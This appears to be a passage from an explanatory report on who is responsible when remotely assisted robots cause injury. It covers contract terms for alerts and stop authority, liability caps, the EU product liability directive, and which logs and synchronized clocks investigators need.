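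Adding a remote helper creates more ways for a duty to be left without a clearly responsible company. Suppose a helper notices that an arm is dropping parcels because its suction cup is worn, and alerts the site. Nobody comes, the arm keeps running, and a heavy parcel falls on a worker. The provider can say that it sent the alert, and the owner can say that the helper should have stopped the arm. A good contract specifies in advance who may stop the robot, who must respond to an alert and how soon, and who may restart the robot.

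A provider that earns a bonus for answering within five seconds has a reason to hurry its helpers, so the contract should also measure accuracy and let helpers refuse to answer when a picture is unclear. A liability cap can leave the site owner with most of the cost of an injury claim. If a provider charges $2,000 a month and limits its liability to a year's fees, it pays at most $24,000 towards a $500,000 claim, unless the law overrides the cap.

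These terms bind only the companies that sign them, and an injured visitor can still claim against any company that is liable by law. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products, including software, sold from 9 December 2026. Victims must prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not negligence. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, a court can presume that the product was defective.

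### Records that can settle a dispute

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that statistics on robot accidents are hard to find. Its researchers knew of only one case in which a shopping-mall security robot had hurt a child, and only because the national press reported it. Investigators who do learn of an accident need records showing what each person could have done.

| Question about the person | Records that help to answer it |
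|---|---|
| What did they know? | The exact picture, question and options on their screen, and what the robot's sensors detected |
| How much time did they have? | When the robot sent the request, when it appeared and when the answer arrived, plus the latency and the number of other requests waiting |
| What were they allowed to do? | Their training, permissions and instructions on that day |
| What could they change? | Each command, whether the robot carried it out or rejected it, and which safeguards were on |

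The records must also identify the software version, because an update may change how the robot responds to the same answer. German law already requires driverless cars to store much of this, including latency, available bandwidth and the commands people send them. The AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

The robot's clock and the helper's clock also have to be synchronized. If the robot's clock is half a second behind, a stop command that the helper sent 0.3 seconds before a collision will appear in the log 0.2 seconds after it, and a helper who acted in time will seem to have acted late.

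Whoever controls the records has an interest in what they show. A provider could keep the helper's click but delete the blurred picture that explains it. The contract should require every company to preserve its records after an incident and to give the other companies, investigators and the helper access to them. Video from homes and hospitals needs stricter limits, such as automatic deletion after a few weeks unless someone reports an incident.
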